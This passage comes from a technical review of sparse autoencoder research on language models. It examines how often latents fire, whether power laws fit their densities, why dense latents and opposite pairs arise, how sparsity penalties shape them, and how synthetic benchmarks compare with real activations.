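The log-uniform data come closest to the firing frequencies found in language models. However, 10% is a working guideline, and some of the silent latents may be training failures that don't correspond to any feature.

Llama Scope also reports that wider autoencoders have histograms shifted to the left. This is partly arithmetic, because the mean density is the average L0 divided by the number of latents. With k fixed at 50, quadrupling the number of latents cuts the mean density to a quarter, a shift of 0.6 on the log10 scale.

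| Activations | Latents or features | L0 | Mean density or firing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (*Llama Scope*) | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (*Llama Scope*) | 131,072 | 50 | 0.04% |
| SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | 16,384 | 34 | 0.21% |
| Constant-probability data (Korznikov and colleagues) | 3,200 | 20 | 0.63% |

The leftward shift is therefore weak evidence that wider autoencoders find rarer features. Bricken and colleagues have better evidence because they used an L1 penalty, which does not fix L0 in advance. As they widened the autoencoder at a constant penalty, they kept finding more latents and rarer ones, and concluded that they had not exhausted the features of even a one-layer model. However, some of the rarer latents may be fragments of common features.

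Raising L0 at a fixed width increases the mean density, so going from an L0 of 10 to 2,000 multiplies it by 200. Individual latents may not all shift by the same amount. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), researchers compared BatchTopK autoencoders with L0s from 10 to 2,000 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents fire too often while others still fire too rarely, because BatchTopK can't adjust the threshold for each latent separately. A density histogram therefore depends on the autoencoder's width, L0 and selection rule as well as on the language model.

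### Is the distribution Zipf-like?

Under a power law, a latent's density falls as a fixed power of its rank, so log density plotted against log rank is a straight line. Two studies have fitted power laws to the latent densities of language model autoencoders.

Ayonrinde used a version of Zipf's law with an offset:

density of latent i ∝ 1 / (i + β)^α

For autoencoders on 768-dimensional activations, the size of GPT-2 small's, he found α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. In his plotted example, the curve fits with an R² of 0.982 (1 is a perfect fit), or 0.996 for just the latents ranked 100 to 20,000.

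Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted power laws to the latent densities of three TopK autoencoders trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with k set to 64, 128 and 256, so the mean density was 0.39% in all three. The exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, and R² was between 0.868 and 0.887. The curves were slightly flatter for larger autoencoders. Peter and Søgaard describe the middle of the distribution as an approximate power law, with a sharp drop in the tail.

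#### Where the power law fails

A pure power law with these exponents can't hold for the most common latents. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. If density were proportional to 1/i, the most common latent would have to fire 2.9 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. Ayonrinde's offset of 6.8 flattens the top of the curve, so that latent would fire on 49% of tokens.

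The drop among the rarest latents also seems to be real, even though Peter and Søgaard measured densities on only 100,000 tokens. If we extend a power law with an exponent of 1.2 to the end of their smallest autoencoder's list, the rarest latent should still fire about 11 times in that sample. With an exponent of 1 and their largest autoencoder, it should fire more than 30 times. The sample is therefore large enough to show that densities fall below the power law, but not by how much. The autoencoders were also trained on only 50 million tokens, so some rare latents might have become more useful with longer training.

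A log-normal distribution would also produce a curve that is too flat at the top and too steep at the bottom. Neither study compares a log-normal with a power law when presenting its fits, and a high R² doesn't rule out a log-normal. If densities were exactly log-normal, a straight line fitted to log density and log rank would have an R² of about 0.82, however wide the distribution. Leaving out the rarest tenth of latents, as might happen if they never fired in the sample, would raise the R² to 0.89. Peter and Søgaard's R² values are about what a log-normal could give.

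A log-normal distribution does not explain Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 for the middle ranks as well. In a list of 32,768 log-normal densities, ranks 100 to 20,000 would give about 0.96. This favours a power law in that range if he calculated R² from the logarithms of the densities. On the raw densities, a few common latents would dominate the result.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports approximately Zipfian statistics, but for the number of documents that contain each latent, which its search method uses. The paper trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on document search models, and treated the latents as words in a search index. Document counts shrink the differences between common latents. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens would already appear in 87% of 200-token documents. The models also produce representations for search rather than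 generating text. The result makes a heavy tail more plausible in general, but it can't establish the exponent for token densities in a language model.

The evidence supports describing latent densities as heavy-tailed, and an exponent near 1 fits the middle ranks of a few autoencoders fairly well. The evidence does not establish a power law across the whole range, and it is weaker still for true features, because splitting, merging and absorption can all change the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) presents a theory in which the exponent of the feature frequencies helps determine whether a larger autoencoder uses its new latents for rare features or for a few common ones. The researchers could not say which happens in practice, partly because they did not know the distribution of true feature frequencies.

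#### Comparison with the synthetic curves

SynthSAEBench uses an exponent of 0.5, about half of what the two studies measured for latents. The flatter curve keeps the average L0 from falling too low, but an offset would do the same. With an exponent of 1 and an offset just under 11, 16,384 independent features would have a maximum probability of 0.4 and an average L0 of 34. The benchmark could have followed the measured curve more closely and kept its published L0.

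The median density divided by the mean is a simple measure of how unequal a distribution is. With 32,768 latents, Ayonrinde's curve gives a ratio of about 0.24. The ratio is 1 for the constant-probability data, 0.07 for the log-uniform data, and roughly 0.5 for the base probabilities of SynthSAEBench if we use the linearly stretched curve. By this measure, the latent densities are more unequal than the benchmark's features but less unequal than the log-uniform ones. If the same curve applied to the narrower Llama Scope autoencoders, their median density would be about 0.04%. This is a rough guess, since the curve comes from a much smaller model.

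#### Token frequencies as a substitute

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study a toy model in which feature i fires independently with probability proportional to 1/i^α. To relate it to real language models, they treat each vocabulary token as a feature instead of using sparse autoencoder latents. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so they use α = 1 as the relevant case for language.

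Tokens are convenient because researchers can list and count them exactly. But the counts describe the text rather than the model's activations, and like any word count, they allow only one active feature per position. The toy model's default L0 of 1 matches this. With α = 1 and 1,000 features, L0 could rise only to about 7.5, because no probability can exceed 1.

The substitution barely weakens their main result. When the toy model represents all its features in superposition, its loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for a wide range of exponents. But citing their exponent as a measurement of how often features fire would be a mistake.

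### How many latents fire on each token

Densities are the column averages of the firing matrix. Its row sums are the number of latents active on each token. These are harder to study because TopK fixes them at k regardless of the language model's activations. Ayonrinde considers this a key drawback, since some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. His alternative, the Mutual Choice autoencoder, is very similar to BatchTopK.

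Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per sample (L0) in BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80. Independent rare features could not produce this range, because the standard deviation of their L0 is close to the square root of its mean. For even one sample in a million to have at most one active feature, the mean would have to be below about 17, and a sample with 80 active features would then be more than 15 standard deviations above it.

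SynthSAEBench comes closer because its hierarchy makes features fire in groups. Its samples have a mean of 34 active features and a standard deviation of roughly 11, so samples with one active feature (three standard deviations below the mean) or 80 (about four above) would be rare but possible.

Some of the variation in BatchTopK may come from the length of the activation vectors. BatchTopK keeps the largest values in the batch, so a token with a long vector tends to get more latents than one with a short vector, even if both contain the same number of features. Ayonrinde removed this effect by rescaling every activation to the same length before training.

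A JumpReLU autoencoder can also use a different number of latents for each token, but the average L0 doesn't show how much that number varies. Reporting the standard deviation as well would allow a direct comparison with synthetic data. If the standard deviation were well above the square root of the mean, the latents would have to fire together more often than they would by chance.

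## Why do some latents fire on a large share of tokens?

In most language model autoencoders, a few latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on as many as half. These dense latents form the right-hand edge of a density histogram. Bricken and colleagues considered the ultralow-density cluster at the left-hand edge an artefact of training, and researchers long suspected that dense latents were artefacts too.

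Dense latents may instead reflect directions that a language model uses on almost every token, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations only with latents that fire almost as often. If so, synthetic data without such directions omit a real feature of the model's activations. If dense latents are artefacts, synthetic data don't have to include such directions, because an autoencoder trained on the data should produce dense latents anyway.

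### Evidence for a training artefact

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the same few dense latents kept appearing in several autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly towards the end of the context. The next fired on about 35%, more strongly towards the beginning. The third responded to the first token of the context, but it fired on about 30% of all tokens, and a random sample of its firings on other tokens showed no common theme.

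The ten densest latents often included two whose decoder directions were nearly opposite, and the less dense of the two always looked uninterpretable. The researchers conjectured that this was an optimisation failure in which the denser latent sometimes fires when it should not and the opposite latent cancels the error.

Dense latents could also come from the way training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations whose average, μ, is large compared with the variation between tokens. Before training, the value that latent i computes for an activation x has a constant part and a varying part:

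eᵢ · x = eᵢ · μ + eᵢ · (x − μ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction. The latent fires on every token if the constant part is large and positive, and never fires if it is large and negative. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a ReLU encoder with random starting weights, they derive that a latent has probability Φ(−4.26/γ) of never firing on 100,000 samples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the same share of latents should fire on every sample.

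This share is about 39% for AlphaFold3, a protein model with a γ of about 15. It is about one in 100,000 at γ = 1, and GPT-2's γ is below 1. Simon and colleagues studied dead latents and did not track how many always-on latents survive training. But they could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, so a large average is probably a minor cause of dense latents in language models.

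### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested the artefact explanation directly in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and identified its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built from them. They removed the part of each activation that lay in this subspace and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained another autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the procedure with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents.

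At both widths, the new autoencoder learned virtually no dense latents once the dense subspace was removed, while the control autoencoder still had many. Because k was the same, the total number of firings could not have fallen. The new autoencoder instead spread them over latents that fire less often. The need to fill k places therefore can't explain the dense latents by itself.

Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number stayed constant after about the first 100,000 steps, while ultralow-density latents continued to die.

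The control matched the number of latents removed, but not how much of the activations they accounted for. Dense latents include a pair that lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most, so removing the dense subspace probably took away much more of the variance than the control did. Sun and colleagues also found a group of dense latents that point along the autoencoder's learned offset. Removing these could remove a large average of the kind Simon and colleagues describe, along with any always-on latents it had caused. The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations, but it cannot show that the language model uses that part for anything.

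### Opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measured how often dense latents come in opposite pairs, using an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

Here eᵢ and wᵢ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i, and cos is cosine similarity. If the encoders of two latents have a cosine of −0.95 and their decoders a cosine of −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but scores close to 1 came only from opposite latents. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, and for a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2.

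Opposite pairs make sense if the underlying direction takes both positive and negative values, because a latent's value cannot be negative. Suppose a direction represents position in the text and runs evenly from −5 at the start to 5 at the end. One latent can represent the positive values and its opposite the negative ones. The autoencoder could instead shift the scale to run from 0 to 10 and use a single latent, but this latent would fire on nearly every token, so L0 would be no lower. It would also incur a larger L1 penalty, because its average value would be 5, compared with a combined average of 2.5 for the pair.

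A workshop paper from earlier in 2025, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that one latent cancels the other's errors, since both would have to be active at once. The two-signed explanation would fit the two densest GPT-2 latents well, because one is stronger late in the context and the other is stronger early, but the researchers did not report whether their directions were opposite.

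The opposite pairs may be specific to autoencoders. Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic looked at the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, a related network that predicts the outputs of a language model's layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They found no opposite pairs. One latent fired where a sentence was unlikely to end and another where it might end, but their cosine similarity was only −0.14. Chen and Batson found plausible meanings for six of the ten, mostly to do with grammar or tokenization. Because the transcoder had 30 million latents, they had expected splitting to break up such common latents. Some remained even at this size, which suggests that dense latents are not simply a result of having too few latents.

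### A stable subspace with unstable latents

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also compares autoencoders trained from different random seeds. Their dense latents span much the same subspace for each seed, but the individual latents point in different directions within it.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose two equally strong directions are in use on every token, with independent, normally distributed values. Two pairs of latents aligned with these directions have an L0 of 2. If we rotate all four latents by 45 degrees, they still reconstruct every activation with an L0 of 2, so training doesn't favor the true directions.

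Now suppose each direction is a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, independently of the other. Latents aligned with the features have an average L0 of 0.02. If the latents are rotated, two must fire whenever either feature is active, so the average is about 0.04. Sparsity therefore favours the true directions of rare features but can't identify those of dense ones.

A dense latent could be a meaningless mixture of two meaningful directions, so being hard to interpret doesn't prove that it is noise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may span the language model's true dense directions without matching them. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post, proposes a penalty against dense latents. A reader objected in a comment that splitting up a dense subspace could raise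 interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features.

Rare latents can also be unstable across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many models and autoencoder variants, but most of the unstable latents it found were rare and responded to particular surface forms.

### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope autoencoders into six classes and wrote an automated test for each class. They used the autoencoders with 16,384 latents, one autoencoder for each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

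| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the context | Latent 8680 in layer 5 marks the beginnings of paragraphs, and inserting extra newlines did not change this |
| Context-binding | When steering changes the topic of the model's continuation, it does so in the expected direction more than 75% of the time | Latents 15275 and 11449 in layer 13 reached 81.5% |
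| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Only 0.4% of latents in layer 25 pass, but 75% of those are dense |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes or suppresses start with the same letter | Latent 15287 in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 tokens start with R |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Many dense latents in early layers reach about 0.8 |
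| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | A pair in layer 12 persisted when L0 and width changed |

The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the usual idea of a feature. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. They then gave another language model examples of where each latent had fired and asked which latent's examples the continuation resembled. That model found the answer unclear in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71.1% when they came from other texts.

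The direction may mark which of the current text's topics is active, with the topics themselves changing from text to text. If so, it differs from a feature in synthetic data, which by definition represents one fixed property. But Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the direction has a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise.

The nullspace latents have a clearer reason to be dense. At the end of the network, Gemma rescales each activation to a standard length, then multiplies it by a matrix that produces a score for each possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores directly. But a large value along one of them makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else, which moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. A model can use such a direction to set its confidence, and it makes a prediction with some level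 of confidence on every token.

The activations of latents 13748 and 14325 in layer 25 correlate strongly with this uncertainty. Removing their direction made the predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed. This experiment is better evidence of a function than the position and meaningful-word tests because it changed the activations rather than only measuring a correlation. Removing some other nullspace latents had little effect, so a latent can pass the nullspace test without controlling confidence.

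An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The larger study narrows this claim, finding that one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the leading direction, but that the others have little of their length in the top five directions combined.

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of all dense latents. The share is higher at layer 25, where nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense ones and alphabet latents 20%. Even these figures overstate how much is understood, because they include the principal component latents as a class, although nobody knows what most of them mean.

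#### Changes across layers

The classes appear at different depths. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Dense alphabet latents appear only at the end, just before the model predicts the next token.

The share of dense latents is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 have brief spikes in the number of latents just above the 5% and 10% thresholds, but not above the 20% threshold. Sun and colleagues attribute these spikes to variability in training, so they accept the artefact explanation in part.

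They also compared layers by measuring the angles between the subspaces spanned by latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces overlap heavily among layers 0 to 4 and again among layers 10 to 22, while those of the last few layers are different. Random sets of non-dense latents show almost no overlap between layers. Each layer's autoencoder was trained separately, so accidents of training are unlikely to have produced the overlap among dense latents. Directions that persist in the activations from one layer to the next would explain it.

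### How the sparsity rule affects the number of dense latents

An L1 penalty grows with a latent's value, while L0 penalties and TopK depend only on whether the latent is active. L1 should therefore discourage using a latent for a strong, always-active direction more than L0 or TopK does.

Suppose that a dense direction has a value of 10 on every token and a rare feature has a value of 2 when it fires. If we ignore overlap and shrinkage, the error removed by representing each is the square of its value:

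| Direction | Squared error removed | Per unit of L1 penalty | Per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and dense, value 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Rare, value 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak and dense, value 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The strong dense direction is the best use of capacity under both rules, but it is 25 times better than the rare feature when the autoencoder limits active latents (L0) and only 5 times better under L1. The weak dense direction is the worst use under both, by a wider margin under L0. L0 rules should therefore produce more latents that fire often and strongly than L1 does, and fewer that fire often but weakly.

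In 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and L1 autoencoders with a Gated one. A Gated autoencoder has a separate gate that decides which latents are active, but its training still uses an L1 penalty. They counted the latents above two density thresholds:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
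| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK autoencoder with k = 20 had four times as many latents with densities above 1% as the L1 autoencoder, even though its L0 was about half as large, which should have made its latents rarer. This supports the cost argument. The L1 autoencoder relied much more on rare latents. More than half of its latents active on an average token must have had densities below 0.1%, because its 13 latents above 1% could contribute at most 13 to its L0 of 38, and the other 347 above 0.1% could contribute at most 3.5.

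Cunningham and Conerly write that TopK and Gated autoencoders both have more dense latents than the L1 autoencoder, but for the Gated autoencoder this is true only at the 0.1% threshold. At 1% it had fewer, as we would expect from the L1 penalty, which both autoencoders use. None of these counts uses the 10% threshold, but Cunningham and Conerly also describe a TopK run with k = 100 in which dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. They were less worried about the dense latents in runs with a low k, and recommended aiming for greater sparsity.

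*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) provides a cleaner test of the penalty. It introduced JumpReLU autoencoders and compared them with Gated and TopK ones on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. A Gated autoencoder whose two encoders share weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, so the main difference is that Gated autoencoders train with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU ones with an L0 penalty. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, except at very low L0, where all three had almost none.

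Gated autoencoders had about as many latents above the 1% threshold as JumpReLU ones, but considerably more at higher L0. This would fit the prediction about weak dense latents, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not propose that explanation or report how strongly these latents fired. They also did not include a plain L1 autoencoder, so the two comparisons support the argument about sparsity penalties but do not settle it.

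### How much of L0 dense latents use

In each of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 0.06% of the latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 78 latents out of 131,072, but 78 such latents would still add more than 7.8 to the average L0.

An opposite pair that covers every token adds exactly 1 to L0, because one of its two latents is always active. Ten such pairs would add 10. That is a fifth of the total in an autoencoder with an L0 of 50, leaving 40 active latents for everything else, and half the total in one with an L0 of 20. If a threshold removes values near zero and each latent fires on only 30% of tokens, the ten pairs add 6 instead of 10.

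In an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues count 21 dense alphabet latents and say that these are 20% of the dense ones, which implies roughly 105 dense latents in total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they contribute more than 10 to L0, though they are only 0.6% of the latents.

Evaluations that sample latents at random will often miss the dense ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues automatically scored 1,000 random latents from each autoencoder and found the three variants about equally interpretable. If 0.06% of latents are dense, such a sample would contain fewer than one dense latent on average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later argued that a plain average over latents can mislead for this reason, and explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

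Opposite pairs also affect the spread of L0. If exactly one latent in each of ten pairs fires on every token, the pairs add 10 to the mean L0 and nothing to the variance. Twenty independent features that each fire with probability 0.5 would also add 10 to the mean, but they would add 5 to the variance. A language model autoencoder with many such pairs could therefore have a narrower spread than expected from its mean L0, even if its sparse latents tend to fire together.

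### Dense directions in synthetic data

The common features in synthetic datasets differ considerably from the dense directions that Sun and colleagues describe. In SynthSAEBench, about 15 features are present on more than 10% of samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each feature its own direction and set any negative strength to zero, so a perfect autoencoder would represent each with a single latent and would not need a second one for the opposite direction. Sparsity would also help to identify the individual directions, because even these features are absent on most samples.

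The benchmark's constant offset has a length of only 0.5, while activations have an average length of 28. Common features also add to the average activation, since their strengths are never negative. But a rough calculation from the stated probabilities and strengths gives γ ≈ 0.2, far too low for the starting weights to produce many always-on latents. Simon and colleagues' synthetic activations have a much larger offset in one dimension, but an offset is the same for every sample, so it carries no information about the input.

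The equal probabilities that Elhage and colleagues usually chose rule out any mixture of a few dense directions and many rare ones.

The data from O'Neill and colleagues come closer in one respect, because the strengths can be positive or negative. In their 16-feature dataset, a perfect autoencoder would need two opposite latents for each feature, each firing on about 9% of samples. In the Zipf version, the most common feature would fire on roughly 70% of samples if the program draws three different features in proportion to their weights. That feature is a dense direction planted in the data, and it takes both signs. But the dataset has only 16 features, all fairly common, so it can't be used to study how dense directions compete with thousands of rare features for a limited L0.

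*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a synthetic model with a planted low-rank group of features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the subspace these features span but learned different latents within it. This reproduces the ambiguity, though the paper mainly studies unstable latents that are mostly rare. There seems to be no published generator that combines a dense, two-signed subspace with a large set of rare features, although a brief literature search could easily miss one.

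Such a generator would need only one extra term:

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + Bz + b

The columns of B could be ten perpendicular directions, z would hold ten normally distributed values redrawn for each sample, and b would be the constant offset. An autoencoder would need about twenty latents and ten units of L0 to reconstruct the dense part. The usual scores could count a latent as a failure even if the autoencoder reconstructed the dense part perfectly, because a latent rotated by 45 degrees within a plane has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the nearest planted direction, below a recovery threshold of 0.8. Angles between the planted and learned subspaces would be a better measure.

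SynthSAEBench could also help test the artefact explanation, because none of its planted features takes both signs. If an autoencoder trained on it developed many dense opposite pairs, those pairs would have to come from training or from mixtures of planted features. The pairs in language models would then be weaker evidence of real two-signed directions.

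## How does a feature's frequency affect whether and how an autoencoder learns it?

A common feature gives an autoencoder more to gain and more examples to learn from than a rare one. Suppose an autoencoder has no latent for feature i, whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. Whenever the feature fires with strength cᵢ, the reconstruction misses a piece of length cᵢ, which adds cᵢ² to the squared error. A latent that captures the feature perfectly therefore lowers the average squared error by

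gain = pᵢ × (average of cᵢ² when the feature is active)

When two features are equally strong, learning one with p = 0.05 reduces the autoencoder's average loss 5,000 times as much as learning one with p = 0.00001. In 200 million training samples, the common feature appears 10 million times and the rare one 2,000 times. In batches of 1,024 samples, that is about 51 times per batch for the common feature and about once every 98 batches for the rare one.

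Because the gain depends on the square of the strength, the rare feature could make up for its rarity by firing about 71 times as strongly (the square root of 5,000), but it would still appear only 2,000 times. In the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead made common features slightly stronger, so the gain falls from about 10 for the most common feature to about 0.008 for the rarest. The rarest feature's gain is roughly one part in 100,000 of the activations' average squared length.

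The formula overstates the gain for common features, because the autoencoder's learned offset can already supply a feature's average contribution. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two independent features of strength 1, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2. The latent learned the more common feature, and the offset included the other at its average strength of 0.2. A latent for the missing feature would remove an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0.2. For a feature with p below 0.05, this correction is less than 5%.

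Frequency affects what an autoencoder learns because latents and training examples are limited. A limit on L0 alone would not favour common features, since each firing of a latent adds one to L0 and removes cᵢ² of error, whether the feature is common or rare. If an autoencoder had a latent for every feature and unlimited data, ignoring rare features would not lower its loss.

The order of learning can also change if a common feature needs more than one latent. Suppose a feature on 10% of tokens varies along a curve, and n latents reduce its error to 1/√n of the original. Adding a 101st latent for this feature then lowers the error about as much as adding the first latent for a simple feature of the same strength that appears on 0.005% of tokens. The autoencoder should therefore use at least 101 latents for the curved feature before it learns any equally strong simple feature that is rarer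 than 0.005%.

### Interference between features

Rarity also has an advantage, because rare features seldom fire at the same time. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses autoencoders with at least as many latents as there are features. In one of its examples, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. When the three fire together with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 nearly cancel, and the latents have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder therefore underestimates feature 2, the strongest of the three, and misses feature 3.

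Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can recover every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no sample has more than one active feature. That limit requires an average L0 far below 1, so the proof can't explain why autoencoders would work at an L0 of 34 or 50. The proof also assumes that all features fire with the same probability.

When two opposite features differ in frequency, the rarer one is completely cancelled in a larger share of its appearances. For example, if one feature fires on 40% of samples and its opposite on 0.1%, independently and with the same distribution of strengths, the common feature completely cancels the rare one in 20% of the rare one's appearances. The rare feature completely cancels the common one in only 0.05% of the common one's appearances. Directions in a large model are rarely exact opposites, so the effect there should be much milder.

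### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what an autoencoder learns when it has fewer latents than there are features. Their recovery principle states that it learns the most common features, and that a larger autoencoder keeps these and adds rarer ones. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most K features with positive strengths, and clearly different sums give clearly different activations.
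- Exactly K features are active on each sample, and every combination of strengths can occur.
- No feature always accompanies another. When feature i is active, every other feature is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The autoencoder can use K latents per sample, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Now sort the features from common to rare, and let T(m) be the sum of the firing probabilities of all features after the m-th. This is the average number of active features that would have no latent if an autoencoder with m latents learned the m most common ones. According to Theorem 2, the autoencoder recovers every feature for which

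pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C doesn't depend on the number of latents or features. A feature is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same samples.

The proof starts with groups of features that fire together. If an autoencoder accurately reconstructs all activations built from one group of K features, then some group of K latents must span nearly the same subspace. Comparing overlapping groups can then isolate a single feature. For example, if one group contains "dog" and "French" and another contains "dog" and "noun", their subspaces share the "dog" direction. The proof therefore requires that no feature always accompanies another, because no comparison could separate "dog" from "French" if they always fired together.

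#### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends heavily on the frequency distribution. If all M features have the same probability p, T(m) is (M − m) × p. Even if C were only 1, a feature could meet the condition only if the autoencoder had at least M − 1 latents. This makes sense, because when all features are equally common, nothing determines which of them a small autoencoder should learn.

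In Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform data, the most common feature has a probability of 0.063. With C = 1, an autoencoder would need about 1,860 latents for the 3,200 features before the guarantee covered even this one. In SynthSAEBench, the features beyond the 4,096 most common contribute about 9 to the average L0, so T(4,096) is about 9, which is higher than any probability can be. These figures only illustrate the size of the bound, because neither dataset has a fixed number of active features per sample, and the SynthSAEBench hierarchy also breaks the rule about features that always accompany each other.

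Peng and colleagues show that when feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, the number of features an autoencoder is guaranteed to learn grows at least in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the number of latents. With 1,024 latents, this expression equals 32 at α = 2 but about 3 at α = 1.2. The latent densities that Peter and Søgaard measured have exponents between 1.0 and 1.2, a range in which the theorem guarantees almost no features.

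#### Simulations with different exponents

The bound is probably much too pessimistic. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic data with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and exactly 8 active features per sample. They varied the exponent from 0.8 to 2.4 and the number of latents from 128 to 4,096, and trained each autoencoder on about a billion samples. They also built a hierarchical version with 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children.

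The exponent in these simulations applies to the weights used to choose groups of eight features, and the resulting firing probabilities follow a flatter curve at the top. For the data without a hierarchy, they are approximately:

| Exponent | Commonest feature | Rarest feature | Features above 10% | Appearances of the rarest feature in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 0.05% | 4 | 500,000 |
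| 1.2 | 70% | 0.01% | 12 | 110,000 |
| 1.6 | 90% | 0.0015% | 15 | 16,000 |
| 2.0 | 97% | 0.0002% | 16 | 1,800 |
| 2.4 | 99% | 0.00002% | 15 | 180 |

Peng and colleagues measured recovery by going through the features from most to least common and finding the longest stretch in which the autoencoder had recovered at least 90%. These stretches contained far more features than the theorem guarantees. The researchers suggest that the bound is loose because it covers every autoencoder with a low enough error, while training may produce especially good ones.

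Most of the detailed results are for an exponent of 1.6. With this exponent and no hierarchy in the data, 94% to 96% of latents had a close match in every larger autoencoder, judged by when they fired. But an exponent of 1.6 produces a feature that is active on about 90% of samples, which is more extreme than the latent densities in language models. Exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 are more relevant to language models, but the theorem doesn't cover 0.8.

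The theorem also requires k, the number of latents the autoencoder may use per sample, to equal the true number of active features. Peng and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 32 on data with 8 active features and found that k could differ somewhat from 8. When k was far too low, latents often kept similar directions across autoencoder sizes but fired on different samples. A wrong k is therefore more likely to change a latent's density than its direction.

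### Matching latents across autoencoder sizes

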